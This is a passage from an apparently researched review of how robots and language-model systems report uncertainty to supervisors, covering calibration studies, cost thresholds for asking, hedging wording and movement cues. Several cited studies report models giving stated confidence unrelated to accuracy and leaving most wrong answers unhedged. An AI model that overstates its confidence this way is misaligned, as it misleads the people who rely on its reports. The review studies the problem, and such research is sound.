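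The models' apparent caution depended largely on the layout of the question. At first, three models declined to diagnose most failures, while the other three nearly always named a cause. Pathak and Krishna then moved "cannot be determined" from the bottom of the list of answers to the top for three models and two types of failure. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type, refusals fell from between 78% and 100% to between 0% and 6%, although one model still refused 25% of the time with a different wording. With the refusal option at the top, Qwen chose the second answer on the list for 33 of 35 grasp failures. The only refusals that persisted in every version were those of the two Cosmos models on grasp failures.

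The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. Qwen's rating was 50 for every grasp failure, and the larger Cosmos model's was 100, even when its answer was that the cause could not be determined. When the models had to name a cause, their ratings varied a little but had almost no relation to whether their answers were right. A filter with an 80% threshold on these ratings would block every answer from Qwen and pass every answer from Cosmos. A ranked list would be little safer if its order also depended on the layout of the question.

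The models were poor at the diagnosis itself. On grasp failures, none scored higher from images than the 40% achievable by always naming the most common cause. On detection failures, two results, 39% and 42%, exceeded the equivalent baseline of 31%, although the paper describes accuracy as never above it. With only 36 test cases, both could be luck, and both are far below the simple classifier's 91%.

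When Pathak and Krishna gave the models the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six each diagnosed between 46% and 54% of grasp failures correctly. The models' stated confidence was still unhelpful, and Pixtral's tended to be higher when it was wrong (a rank correlation of −0.44). But Pixtral's internal probability for its chosen answer was positively correlated with correctness (+0.50). Designers may therefore do better to use a model's internal probability than to ask it for a rating, though this worked for only one of the six models.

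Pathak and Krishna tested small models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, but not the leading commercial ones. They had only 35 or 36 test cases for each type of failure. The simulator also accounts for part of the contrast between cameras and force data, because it does not draw the signs that a real camera might catch, such as an arm sagging under a heavy load. The tests are good evidence that a stated confidence figure can be meaningless, but they do not show how often it is.

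### When to act, ask or consult another sensor

Pathak and Krishna also worked out when a robot should act on its own diagnosis and when it should first ask a person. They weighed each action in units of one retry. A correct repair counts as 1, and a wrong repair counts as 11 because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start again. A question counts as 3 because it interrupts the person. A script plays the person, and its answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%.

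Let *p* be the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right.

1. If the robot acts at once, it pays 1 with probability *p* and 11 otherwise. The expected cost is *p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 11 − 10*p*.
2. If it asks, it pays 3 for the question. A right answer then leads to a repair that costs 1, and a wrong answer to one that costs 11. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected cost is 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.05 × 11 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*p*) = 6 − 1.5*p*.
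3. The two costs are equal when 11 − 10*p* = 6 − 1.5*p*, which gives *p* = 5 ÷ 8.5, or about 0.59.

The robot should act if its chance of being right is above 59%, and otherwise ask. For a robot that is right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80%, the expected loss is 4.8 if it asks and 3.0 if it acts.

If a question costs *c* instead of 3, the same steps give a threshold of (8 − *c*) ÷ 8.5.

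| Cost of a question | Ask if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 8 or more | Never ask |

A wrong repair costs 10 more than a right one, so every rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of a right repair lowers the expected cost by 1. A question that costs 3 is therefore worth asking only if it raises that chance by more than 30 points.

The models did not follow the rule, even when the prompt stated the costs. Qwen and Pixtral asked every time, even when a question cost 10, while Llama asked in fewer than a third of cases when a question cost only 1. Neither Qwen nor the larger Cosmos model ever asked an open question about what had gone wrong. They mostly asked the person to confirm a particular cause. A supervisor who receives such a question sees one possible explanation and may not think of the others.

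Asking still helped a great deal. The four models for which Pathak and Krishna report results chose the right repair between 70% and 81% of the time when they asked, close to the scripted person's reliability. But the scripted answers used the same words as the list of causes. In a further test, the answers gave the same information indirectly, with remarks such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". Two models lost little accuracy, but Qwen fell from 79% to 54% and the smaller Cosmos model from 77% to 48%. Without help, that Cosmos model was right on 31% of grasp failures and 39% of detection failures, so an indirect answer raised its accuracy by at most 17 points. By the 30-point rule, that gain was too small to justify asking.

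The robot may also be able to check another of its sensors before interrupting anyone. Pathak and Krishna set the cost of reading the force data at 0.5, so a reading is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right repair by more than 5 percentage points. On grasp failures, Qwen was right 31% of the time with images alone and 51% with images and force data, which gives these expected costs.

| Choice | Expected cost |
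|---|---|
| Act on the images alone | 7.9 |
| Read the force data, then act | 6.4 |
| Ask a person, when a question costs 3 | 5.5 |
| Ask a person, when a question costs 6 | 8.5 |

Qwen should therefore ask a question when asking costs 3 and read the force data when asking costs 6. The larger Cosmos model should never read the force data, because it diagnosed failures no better with the data than without. The simple classifier, which was 99% accurate on the same data, would bring the expected cost down to about 1.6. It was trained on failures from the same simulator, so it might do worse elsewhere, but its advantage here suggests that a small program built for one sensor can be a better source of explanations than a general model.

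For an underwater vehicle, the equivalent of reading another sensor is requesting its latest depth or motor readings before answering the supervisor. This takes time and uses the slow acoustic link, but it may resolve the uncertainty without showing the supervisor a doubtful reason.

The rule also makes a fixed threshold such as 80% hard to defend, because the right threshold depends on how much harm errors and interruptions cause. The value of *p* should not come from the model's own rating either. Pathak and Krishna advise staging each type of failure before a robot enters service, counting how often the robot's diagnosis is right, and repeating the count whenever the model or the environment changes.

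That measurement needs a fair number of staged failures. Pathak and Krishna used 25 of each type, and 8 correct diagnoses out of 25 would be compatible with a true accuracy of 17% to 52%. At a question cost of 3, the robot should ask at any accuracy in that range, but at a cost of 5 the decision could depend on the true accuracy. A single accuracy figure also treats all failures of one type alike. Designers can learn from it that a system's explanations of grasp failures are usually wrong, but not which explanations are right.

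### Confidence in newer robot models

Better confidence figures would let a robot tell one case from the next. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Their confidence figures concern whether the robot will complete its task rather than why it did something, but a supervisor could use either kind to decide when to step in.

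Zollo and Zemel reduced calibration error by rewording an instruction in several ways ("pick up the coffee cup", "grab the mug") and averaging the model's confidence across the versions. They also proposed correcting the confidence for each dimension of movement separately. They worked only in simulation, with models that choose each movement from a fixed set of options and give every option a probability.

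Many newer robot models generate continuous movements without giving probabilities for them. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal state with its states at the same stage of successful demonstrations, since an unfamiliar state suggests that the robot may fail. It then uses a small set of successes and failures to convert this comparison into a probability of success.

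Simulated tests with π0.5, a recent model of this type, compared the new method with stating the average success rate every time. The constant guess had the lower calibration error, with an average gap between confidence and success of 1.7 percentage points, against 6.2 for the new method. But it gave failures and successes the same score, so it could not tell them apart. Given one failure and one success, the new method would rate the failure as riskier about 88% of the time. Because π0.5 succeeded in about 91% of trials, the constant guess would always pass a filter requiring 80% confidence, even when the robot was about to fail.

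Huang and colleagues also ran 151 trials with a real robot arm.

| Task | Successes | Average gap between confidence and success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 10 points |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 5 points |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 16 points |

The robot's stated confidence was least accurate on the towel task, where the robot failed half the time and a supervisor would most need an accurate estimate. But about 50 trials per task is too few to measure these gaps precisely.

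A robot's confidence can help determine when it needs help, even if that confidence is imperfect. In simulation, Huang and colleagues briefly handed control to an expert program in the 10% of trials with the lowest confidence, which raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%. Choosing 9% of trials at random raised it only to 89.7%. But they identified the low-confidence trials from complete recordings, which a robot would not have during a mission. More help was also not always better. The success rate was 92.0% when the expert stepped in on 30% of trials.

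As with prediction sets, the error rates promised for a failure monitor are least dependable in unfamiliar conditions. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that warns of a coming failure. Designers choose a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures that the monitor must catch in time. On familiar tasks, it met both targets in every run where it could certify that it would. On new tasks, it kept within the false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods.

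The monitor also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. On new tasks, the accuracy of its top three guesses was up to 44% higher than that of a method that always names the most common kinds. A short list like this could still be useful when the first guess is wrong. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) similarly proposes that a robot predicting what a person will do next should keep several plausible intentions open, so that it can wait or ask instead of committing early to the highest-scoring one.

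### What the doubt is about

A confidence figure is more useful if the robot can work out where its doubt comes from. Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, did this for a robot's memory of the objects it has passed. A vision-language model describes each object from three viewpoints, and the software measures how much the descriptions disagree. It treats the descriptions as more doubtful when the model assigned a low probability to the words it used. If the total doubt is too high, the software looks for up to two clearer views and merges all the descriptions into one.

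Zewe (2026), in *Clearing up a robot's fuzzy memory*, gives the example of a dark shape on a roof. At first the system could not describe it, then it labelled the shape a squirrel, and it identified it as a chimney after further views.

With the extra views, 92.3% of the uncertain objects fell below the threshold for doubt, compared with 34.2% when the software chose objects for a second look by the quality of the original images and 5.6% when it chose at random. This mainly shows that the descriptions came to agree, and several descriptions can agree on the wrong answer. The robot's accuracy on questions about what it had seen also rose from 71.1% to 76.1%, which is better evidence.

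The software also records both alternatives in the merged entry, such as "white or gray", if the first descriptions conflict and no later view shows which is right. Merging under these rules gave 76.1% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for keeping only the best description. The difference is small and may not come from keeping the alternatives, because the rules also favour the later, clearer views.

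Disagreement between viewpoints reveals doubt about the scene, but a robot can be unsure of other things. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, argues that a single confidence score can hide whether the robot is unsure what the person meant, what state the world is in or what an action will achieve. Each kind of uncertainty calls for a different response, as these invented examples for an underwater vehicle illustrate.

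| Subject of the doubt | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Which of two pipelines the supervisor meant | Ask the supervisor |
| The scene | Whether an object on the sonar is a rock or a piece of pipe | Look again from another angle |
| The effect of an action | Whether surfacing produced a usable GPS position | Check the result, and try another action if it failed |

Separate confidence scores are hard to combine, because one mistake can affect them all. If a robot mistakes a rock for a pipe, it may misread the instruction, choose the wrong action and record the wrong result, and all three parts of its software will still agree. Quartey warns against simply multiplying their scores. If each part is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right 73% of the time, but if they share every error, all three are right 90% of the time and their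 agreement adds no evidence that any of them is right. Quartey presents this as a problem for future research and has not tested a solution.

MIRIAM's explanation of why the vehicle is spiralling may also be uncertain because the chat interface on shore lacks the messages that would reveal the reason, even though the vehicle's own software may already hold it. From a "medium" confidence label, the supervisor cannot tell whether the next message could settle the question or whether a jammed fin would call for an inspection.

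## Expressing uncertainty in words and numbers

MIRIAM's "medium" label is an example of the third policy, graded reporting, which states the software's confidence in each explanation. Its supporters can accept much of the criticism of the other two policies. A supervisor who sees how likely each explanation is can skip the doubtful ones when busy and look into them when a mistake would be serious, so designers do not have to fix one threshold for every situation. Plausible explanations stay on the screen, and weak ones do not look as likely as strong ones. But graded reporting works only if the underlying probabilities are well calibrated and supervisors understand the stated uncertainty and act on it sensibly.

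### The same doubt in four forms

The software could express the probabilities from the earlier example of the spiralling vehicle in several ways.

| Form | GPS fix | Transit to safe depth | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | "It is probably getting a GPS fix" | "It is possibly moving to its safe depth" | "It is unlikely to have a fault" |
| Label | Medium confidence | Low confidence | Low confidence |
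| Percentage | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Frequency | 55 of 100 spirals like this one | 35 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The hedges in the table follow a scale from *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information* (Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser, 2016), which adapted it from World Meteorological Organization guidelines. The scale has nine phrases, including "probable" for 55% to 69%, "likely" for 70% to 89% and "very unlikely" for 1% to 9%. MIRIAM's three labels are coarser. "Medium" overlaps four of the nine phrases, and "low" covers both the transit and the fault, although the transit is three and a half times as likely.

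The lost detail can affect what the supervisor should do. If aborting costs £20,000 and carrying on with a fault costs £500,000, as in the earlier example, aborting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a fault is above 4%. A supervisor can't tell from "low" or "very unlikely" whether the chance is above 4%. They can tell from an accurate percentage, although it may suggest more precision than a hand-built tree of reasons can provide. A frequency makes clear what the number counts, but designers can honestly use one only if they have records of similar spirals and their true causes.

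### How people interpret words and numbers

A scale that matches phrases to probabilities helps only readers who know it, and official scales differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for any probability of at least 66%, while US intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%.

People differ even more when nobody has defined the words. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who led the CIA office that wrote intelligence forecasts, recalls that his board agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 as "a serious possibility". When he later asked the members what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

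Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020), in *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, asked people to match phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly not" to percentages in the context of autonomous vehicles. The answers put the phrases in a recognisable order, but the percentages were less consistent than the researchers had hoped, so they advised using numbers alongside the words. They did not study whether the phrases affect trust in the vehicle.

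Wording does not always change what people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied heavily on language models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty.

Numbers cause difficulties too. Gkatzia and colleagues cite a German-American study in which about 30% of people could not identify the largest risk among 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Giving every frequency out of 100 would avoid that problem. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) cites a study of medical choices in which people did better with percentages ("67%") than with frequencies ("2 out of 3"), although they said they preferred words to numbers.

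Even people who understand percentages may disagree about what a confidence figure refers to. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans who regularly used chatbots and showed them answers with indicators such as "85%". Some took the figure to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

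Someone who thinks the system has already checked its answer will probably check less than someone who expects it to be wrong 15% of the time. A robot's software could make a confidence figure less ambiguous by stating what it measures. "There is a 55% chance that the vehicle is surfacing for a GPS fix" is harder to misread than "GPS fix (55% confidence)".

### Whether stating doubt lowers trust

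Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had only informal feedback from MIRIAM's users to support the worry that hedges lower confidence in the reporting system. Experiments on the question have mostly found little or no loss of trust, and one found a large gain.

The large gain came from Wang, Pynadath and Hill's experiment, which analysed data from 140 people who worked online with a simulated scouting robot. In each of three missions, they searched eight buildings in a town. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person decided whether to put on protective gear. Using the gear took extra time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to start again.

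Three of the six versions of the robot were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some versions gave only their verdict, while others added a percentage ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or described what their camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. The table shows the results for the versions with the faulty camera.

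| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and percentage | Verdict and sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (of 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |

Both additions significantly improved trust, decisions and mission success, but did not significantly change how often people followed the robot. The faulty robot was wrong about 17% of the time, so someone who always obeyed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only its verdict did worse than that, and people who also heard its confidence did better.

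The robot's confidence percentage was useful because it tended to fall when the robot was wrong. For example, if the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up a hostile conversation, the conflicting evidence lowered the percentage.

Neither addition made a significant difference when the robot was always right. People who heard its confidence followed its advice 87.8% of the time, compared with 93.4% for those who heard only the verdict, and their trust was also slightly lower (6.18 against 6.39). MIRIAM's users would have predicted this pattern, and because the robot never erred, every departure from its advice was a mistake. The groups had only 23 and 30 people, too few to rule out a small reduction in compliance or trust from stating confidence.

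People trusted the faulty robot more when it reported its uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues thought this was because the information made the robot more useful. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), supports this view (a POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty). The paper describes another version of the faulty robot that reported its camera and chemical readings but not its microphone readings, so people could not tell when the camera had missed someone. They trusted this robot no more than the one that gave only a verdict (4.28 against 4.31), and used its advice only slightly better.

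Trust ratings may also partly reflect people's own performance. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed data from the scouting experiments. Participants with the same version of the robot received the same advice, but those who made more correct decisions later rated it higher on benevolence and integrity. In the data from the 2016 experiment, correct decisions were not significantly linked to ratings of the robot's ability, but only 78 people had complete ratings for that trait. A stated percentage could therefore raise some trust ratings indirectly, by helping people make correct decisions.

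The scouting experiment tested numbers, so it did not directly address the worry about MIRIAM, which concerned words. Gkatzia and colleagues came closer to testing words with a game in which 442 people used weather forecasts, shown as graphs, text or both, to decide where to send an ice-cream seller. Players also rated their confidence in each choice. They won more money for a confident choice that proved right and lost money for a confident mistake.

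| Forecast | Average winnings | Average confidence in own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 81 | 78.5% |
| Text only | 101 | 66.0% |
| Graphs and text | 118 | 83.7% |

Players won significantly more with graphs and text together than with graphs alone. The text came in two styles. For a 30% chance of rain, one gave the probability in words ("rain being possible - less likely than not"), while the other imitated television forecasters and did not mention rain ("Mainly dry with sunny spells"). Winnings did not differ significantly between the two styles, so the explicit hedges had no detectable effect.

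Players with only text were less confident in their choices than players with only graphs, yet won more on average. This shows that people can feel less sure and still decide at least as well. It doesn't show whether hedges reduce trust in the source, because the players' lower confidence was in their own choices, not in the forecasting system. The overall gain from text came mainly from women, whose winnings averaged 61 with graphs and 114 with text. Men won similar amounts with every kind of forecast.

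A much larger test found that confidence indicators hardly affected trust. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer had a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), wording about sources that expressed confidence, or no indicator. People trusted answers with labels slightly more than answers with percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations, but trust in neither differed significantly from trust in answers with no indicator.

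People also made little use of the confidence level. On average, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their trust changed far more when they learned whether the answer was right, falling by an average of 1.42 points on a five-point scale if it was wrong and rising by 0.45 if it was right. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. This suggests that a confident mistake can reduce trust more than a hedged one, although people who saw high confidence may have had more trust to lose.

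Each participant judged a single answer and did not have to use it to make a decision. A supervisor who sees hundreds of answers can learn how much to trust a system's "85%", as people seem to have done over three missions with the scouting robot.

### When lower trust leads to better decisions

A hedge is useful when it lowers trust in a wrong explanation, but it may do harm when it lowers trust in a right one. An average trust score cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers need to measure separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Higher trust is not always an improvement. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased people's trust in a language model even when the citations did little to support its answer.

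Expressing doubt in the first person can lower people's trust in a system while improving their decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the search engine's answers opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but answered more questions correctly. MIRIAM's users were therefore right that a hedge can lower confidence in a system, but in this experiment that was beneficial.

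Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of guidance for designers, draws on this study. It suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.

People can agree with a system more often when it marks its uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with a language model that marked its uncertainty in various ways, such as for each word or for the whole answer. The table shows how often they agreed with the model.

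| Display | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% |
| Uncertainty of the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Uncertainty of each word | 89% | 57% |

Overall agreement was significantly higher with the word-level marks than with no marks (73% against 67%), but the displays did not differ significantly in how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The marks may have made the model look more careful without showing people where it was wrong.

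The clearest evidence on what makes a hedge useful comes from a puzzle experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). The experiment used recordings in which a person told a language model, GPT-4.1, which pieces to place. The person could see the target pattern but not the pieces or the board, so they depended on the model's messages, much as a supervisor on shore depends on reports from a vehicle. An instruction such as "the pink piece" might fit several pieces, and the model often just repeated the description.

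A new group of 210 people read these exchanges and decided whether to accept each move or to correct or question it. The researchers chose difficult early rounds in which only about 36% of the moves were right. Each person saw one of five versions. The last column of the table combines their results, assuming 36 right moves and 64 wrong ones.

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Sound decisions per 100 moves |
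|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

With only the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped considerably, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare the piece with their instruction. The scouting robot's sensor readings had a similar effect. A vehicle's software might also help its supervisor by reporting the probability of a GPS fix together with the evidence for it, such as the time since the last fix.

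Hedges on wrong moves helped people as much as seeing the board did. But placing these hedges required knowing in advance which moves were wrong. When hedges were instead based on the model's own uncertainty, as they would have to be in a working system, the benefit disappeared. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have been almost as accurate.

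People still responded to the misplaced hedges. They accepted a right move 49% of the time when it came with a hedge, and 87% of the time when the same move came without one. The hedges were worded the same way in both versions, so what mattered was whether they appeared in the right places. One limitation is that participants judged recorded moves and said what they would do, but did not go on to work with the model.

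### Hedges that language models write themselves

MIRIAM's fixed templates always use the same label for a given probability. A language model that writes its own explanations has no such rule, and its use of "probably" may have little to do with how likely the explanation is to be right.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this with five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each of 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody can answer the shorter question reliably, so a model should ask which chief the person means or at least say that it is guessing.

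When questions were incomplete, the models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the full questions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to full questions, a difference that was not significant. They mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 6% of their answers to incomplete questions.

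Across both kinds of question, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a supervisor who checked only the hedged answers would miss those errors. Hedges were somewhat informative, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong compared with 40% of unhedged ones. But about a third of the answers the supervisor checked would be right. Gemma 4 left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron 3 Super left 83%.

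The test may understate how well language models can express doubt. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They also used the lowest available reasoning settings and did not test the leading commercial models.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. It also cites a 2023 study in which models' stated numerical confidence averaged 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. According to a summary of research in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models' expressions of doubt may also not mean what people expect.

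People's dislike of hedges may be part of the cause. Zhou and colleagues examined the human preference data that developers use to train models and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Training on such preferences would teach a model to omit expressions of uncertainty. MIRIAM's users reacted similarly to hedged wording, so designers who adjust a robot's language to users' tastes could make the same mistake.

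A model could also express doubt by asking a question, but the models in the puzzle study rarely did. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the instructions with images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5 16.7% and GPT-5.5 6.2%. The researchers also measured the models' uncertainty by asking them for probabilities. This uncertainty rose when instructions became vaguer, but barely rose when the researchers added similar-looking pieces, even though errors increased from 19% to 50%. The models tended to choose one of the similar pieces almost as confidently as they had chosen the right one.

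The same could happen when two causes produce nearly identical messages from a vehicle. A model might give the GPS fix as the cause without hedging, although the evidence fits the transit to safe depth just as well. Designers can avoid depending on the model's wording by having separate software attach a probability to the explanation the model writes, preferably based on how often similar explanations have proved right.

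## Expressing uncertainty through movement and social cues

A robot working within sight of a person can also show how confident it is by the way it moves. It might wait before picking something up, reach slowly, or draw back halfway. These signals can be stronger or weaker, so they are a kind of graded reporting. But they usually show only the robot's confidence in its next action, whereas a written answer can give a probability for each of several explanations.

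*Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists shrugs, frowns, upturned palms and filler words among the signs by which people recognise one another's uncertainty. Some robots can copy these with a face, gestures, or the tone and pitch of a synthetic voice, and a robot without a face can signal uncertainty with its speed or a light. The short paper does not include an experiment. It warns that a robot that imitates people too closely may seem uncanny.

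People can interpret a robot's pauses and slow movements in several ways. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, had a robot arm carry a cup along the same path at different speeds, with or without a pause, and asked 40 people online to rate each version. The pause made the robot seem less confident, but also less competent and less natural. Moving slowly made it seem slightly less confident and made the cup seem heavier. A supervisor who sees a robot move slowly therefore cannot be sure whether it is uncertain about its plan or carrying a heavy load.

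### Waiting time that follows confidence

Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, linked a robot's waiting and speed to its estimate of its own confidence. The robot had no face or voice, and used an electromagnet to move puzzle pieces while a person told it which piece to take and where to put it. After each word the person said, the software estimated how likely each piece was to be the one they meant.

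1. The robot's confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest pieces. If these are 0.55 and 0.35, its confidence is 0.20.
2. It moves towards the likeliest piece, more slowly when its confidence is low.
3. Above the piece, it waits for 3 × (1 − confidence) seconds before picking it up. A confidence of 0.20 gives a wait of 2.4 seconds, and 0.90 gives 0.3 seconds.
4. If the person objects or describes a different piece, the robot changes its target.

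The wait gives the person time to correct a mistake, even if nobody sees it as a sign of doubt. Hough and Schlangen used a cruder measure of confidence for deciding where to put a piece, which simply fell as time passed after the robot's last action.

Twelve students watched videos of the robot working with someone else. After each piece, they rated how confident the robot seemed, from 1 to 7. In half of the videos it waited and slowed as described, and in the other half it always waited 1.5 seconds and moved at full speed. Hough and Schlangen discarded one student's ratings because he had not followed the instructions. The other eleven students' ratings correlated with the robot's internal confidence at 0.73 when its movement varied and 0.40 when it did not.

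The observers could apparently see how unsure the robot was, not just whether it was unsure. But each correlation comes from 11 people rating the same eight clips, which is thin evidence. The observers were also onlookers with no other task.

The arm's position shows which piece the robot has given the highest probability, but the wait does not show which other pieces are possible or how many there are. For example, the wait is 2.4 seconds both when three pieces have probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 and when one piece has a probability of 0.40 and three others have 0.20 each.

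### Facial expressions chosen from entropy

An animated face can show more kinds of doubt than a bare arm can. Pejsa, Saw and colleagues, in *Natural Communication about Uncertainties in Situated Interaction*, described such a system in 2014. Their Assistant was an animated head on a screen outside an office, where it received visitors. It measured its doubt as entropy, which is calculated from the probability *p* of each possibility:

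*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90% to 10% split has 0.47 bits.

The software also recorded where the doubt probably came from. It then used hand-written rules to choose one of six expressions, such as straining to hear or looking bewildered, and set its strength. The Assistant looked at whoever could help resolve the doubt, or away if nobody present could. When it had several doubts, it gave priority to the most basic, such as whether a visitor was still talking to it.

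In Pejsa and colleagues' example, two visitors stand close together and the Assistant asks whether one of them is John. One answers "yes", but the Assistant cannot tell from its microphones which one spoke. It looks bewildered, says that it cannot tell who is speaking when they stand so close, and asks which of them is John. They move apart and one of them answers. The visitors could see from the Assistant's expression that something was wrong, but they needed the spoken explanation to know what to do.

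Pejsa and colleagues built this scenario as a demonstration and did not run a user study. They also found that subtle changes to an expression could greatly alter the meaning people saw in it.

Entropy is also a limited guide to what a supervisor should know because it ignores which possibility has which probability. In the earlier example of the spiralling vehicle, a GPS fix had a probability of 55% and a fault had a probability of 10%, giving an entropy of 1.34 bits. Swapping these two probabilities would leave the entropy unchanged. A robot's facial expression based on entropy alone would therefore look the same in both cases, although a 55% chance of a fault is far more alarming.

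### Hesitating to gain time

Hesitating can also give a robot time to gather more evidence. Bohus and Horvitz (2014), in *Managing Human-Robot Engagement with Forecasts and… um… Hesitations*, tested this with a small humanoid robot that gave directions near the lifts in a Microsoft building. When someone turned away, the robot often could not tell whether they were leaving or just looking where it had pointed.

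The software estimated the probability that the person was about to leave. If the probability was low, the robot carried on talking, and if it was high, the robot said goodbye. If it was in between, the robot slowly said "So…" and extended an arm, or stayed silent if the person was more likely to leave than stay. It could then offer more help or say goodbye, depending on what the person did next.

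Over 19 days, the robot chose at random among four methods in 509 conversations with passers-by. Two used a cautious rule that detected a departure only when the signs were clear, and two used a model that forecast departures up to five seconds ahead. A professional annotator judged the recordings. An ending was "costly" if the robot tried to continue the conversation while people were leaving, or disrupted their departure by hesitating.

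| Method | Costly endings | Acceptable endings | Ended too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious rule | 47.4% | 40.6% | 12.0% |
| Cautious rule with hesitations | 40.7% | 47.2% | 12.2% |
| Forecast | 41.6% | 41.6% | 16.8% |
| Forecast with hesitations | 22.7% | 60.2% | 17.2% |

Hesitations helped most when a good forecast determined their timing. The annotator rated 81% of them acceptable. Others kept people waiting for an answer, seemed to interrupt them, or stopped them as they were walking away. The ratings measured how smoothly the conversations went, so they do not show whether people understood "So…" as a sign of doubt.

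### Packing pills beside a hesitant robot arm

People may notice that a robot is unsure and still make poor decisions. In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) studied this with 36 people who worked beside a real robot arm at a mock packing station. They told participants that a factory mishap might have made some pills defective. For each package, the arm packed a suspect pill box and showed its confidence that the box was not defective. The participant added a safe box, then either shipped the package or sent it for more testing.

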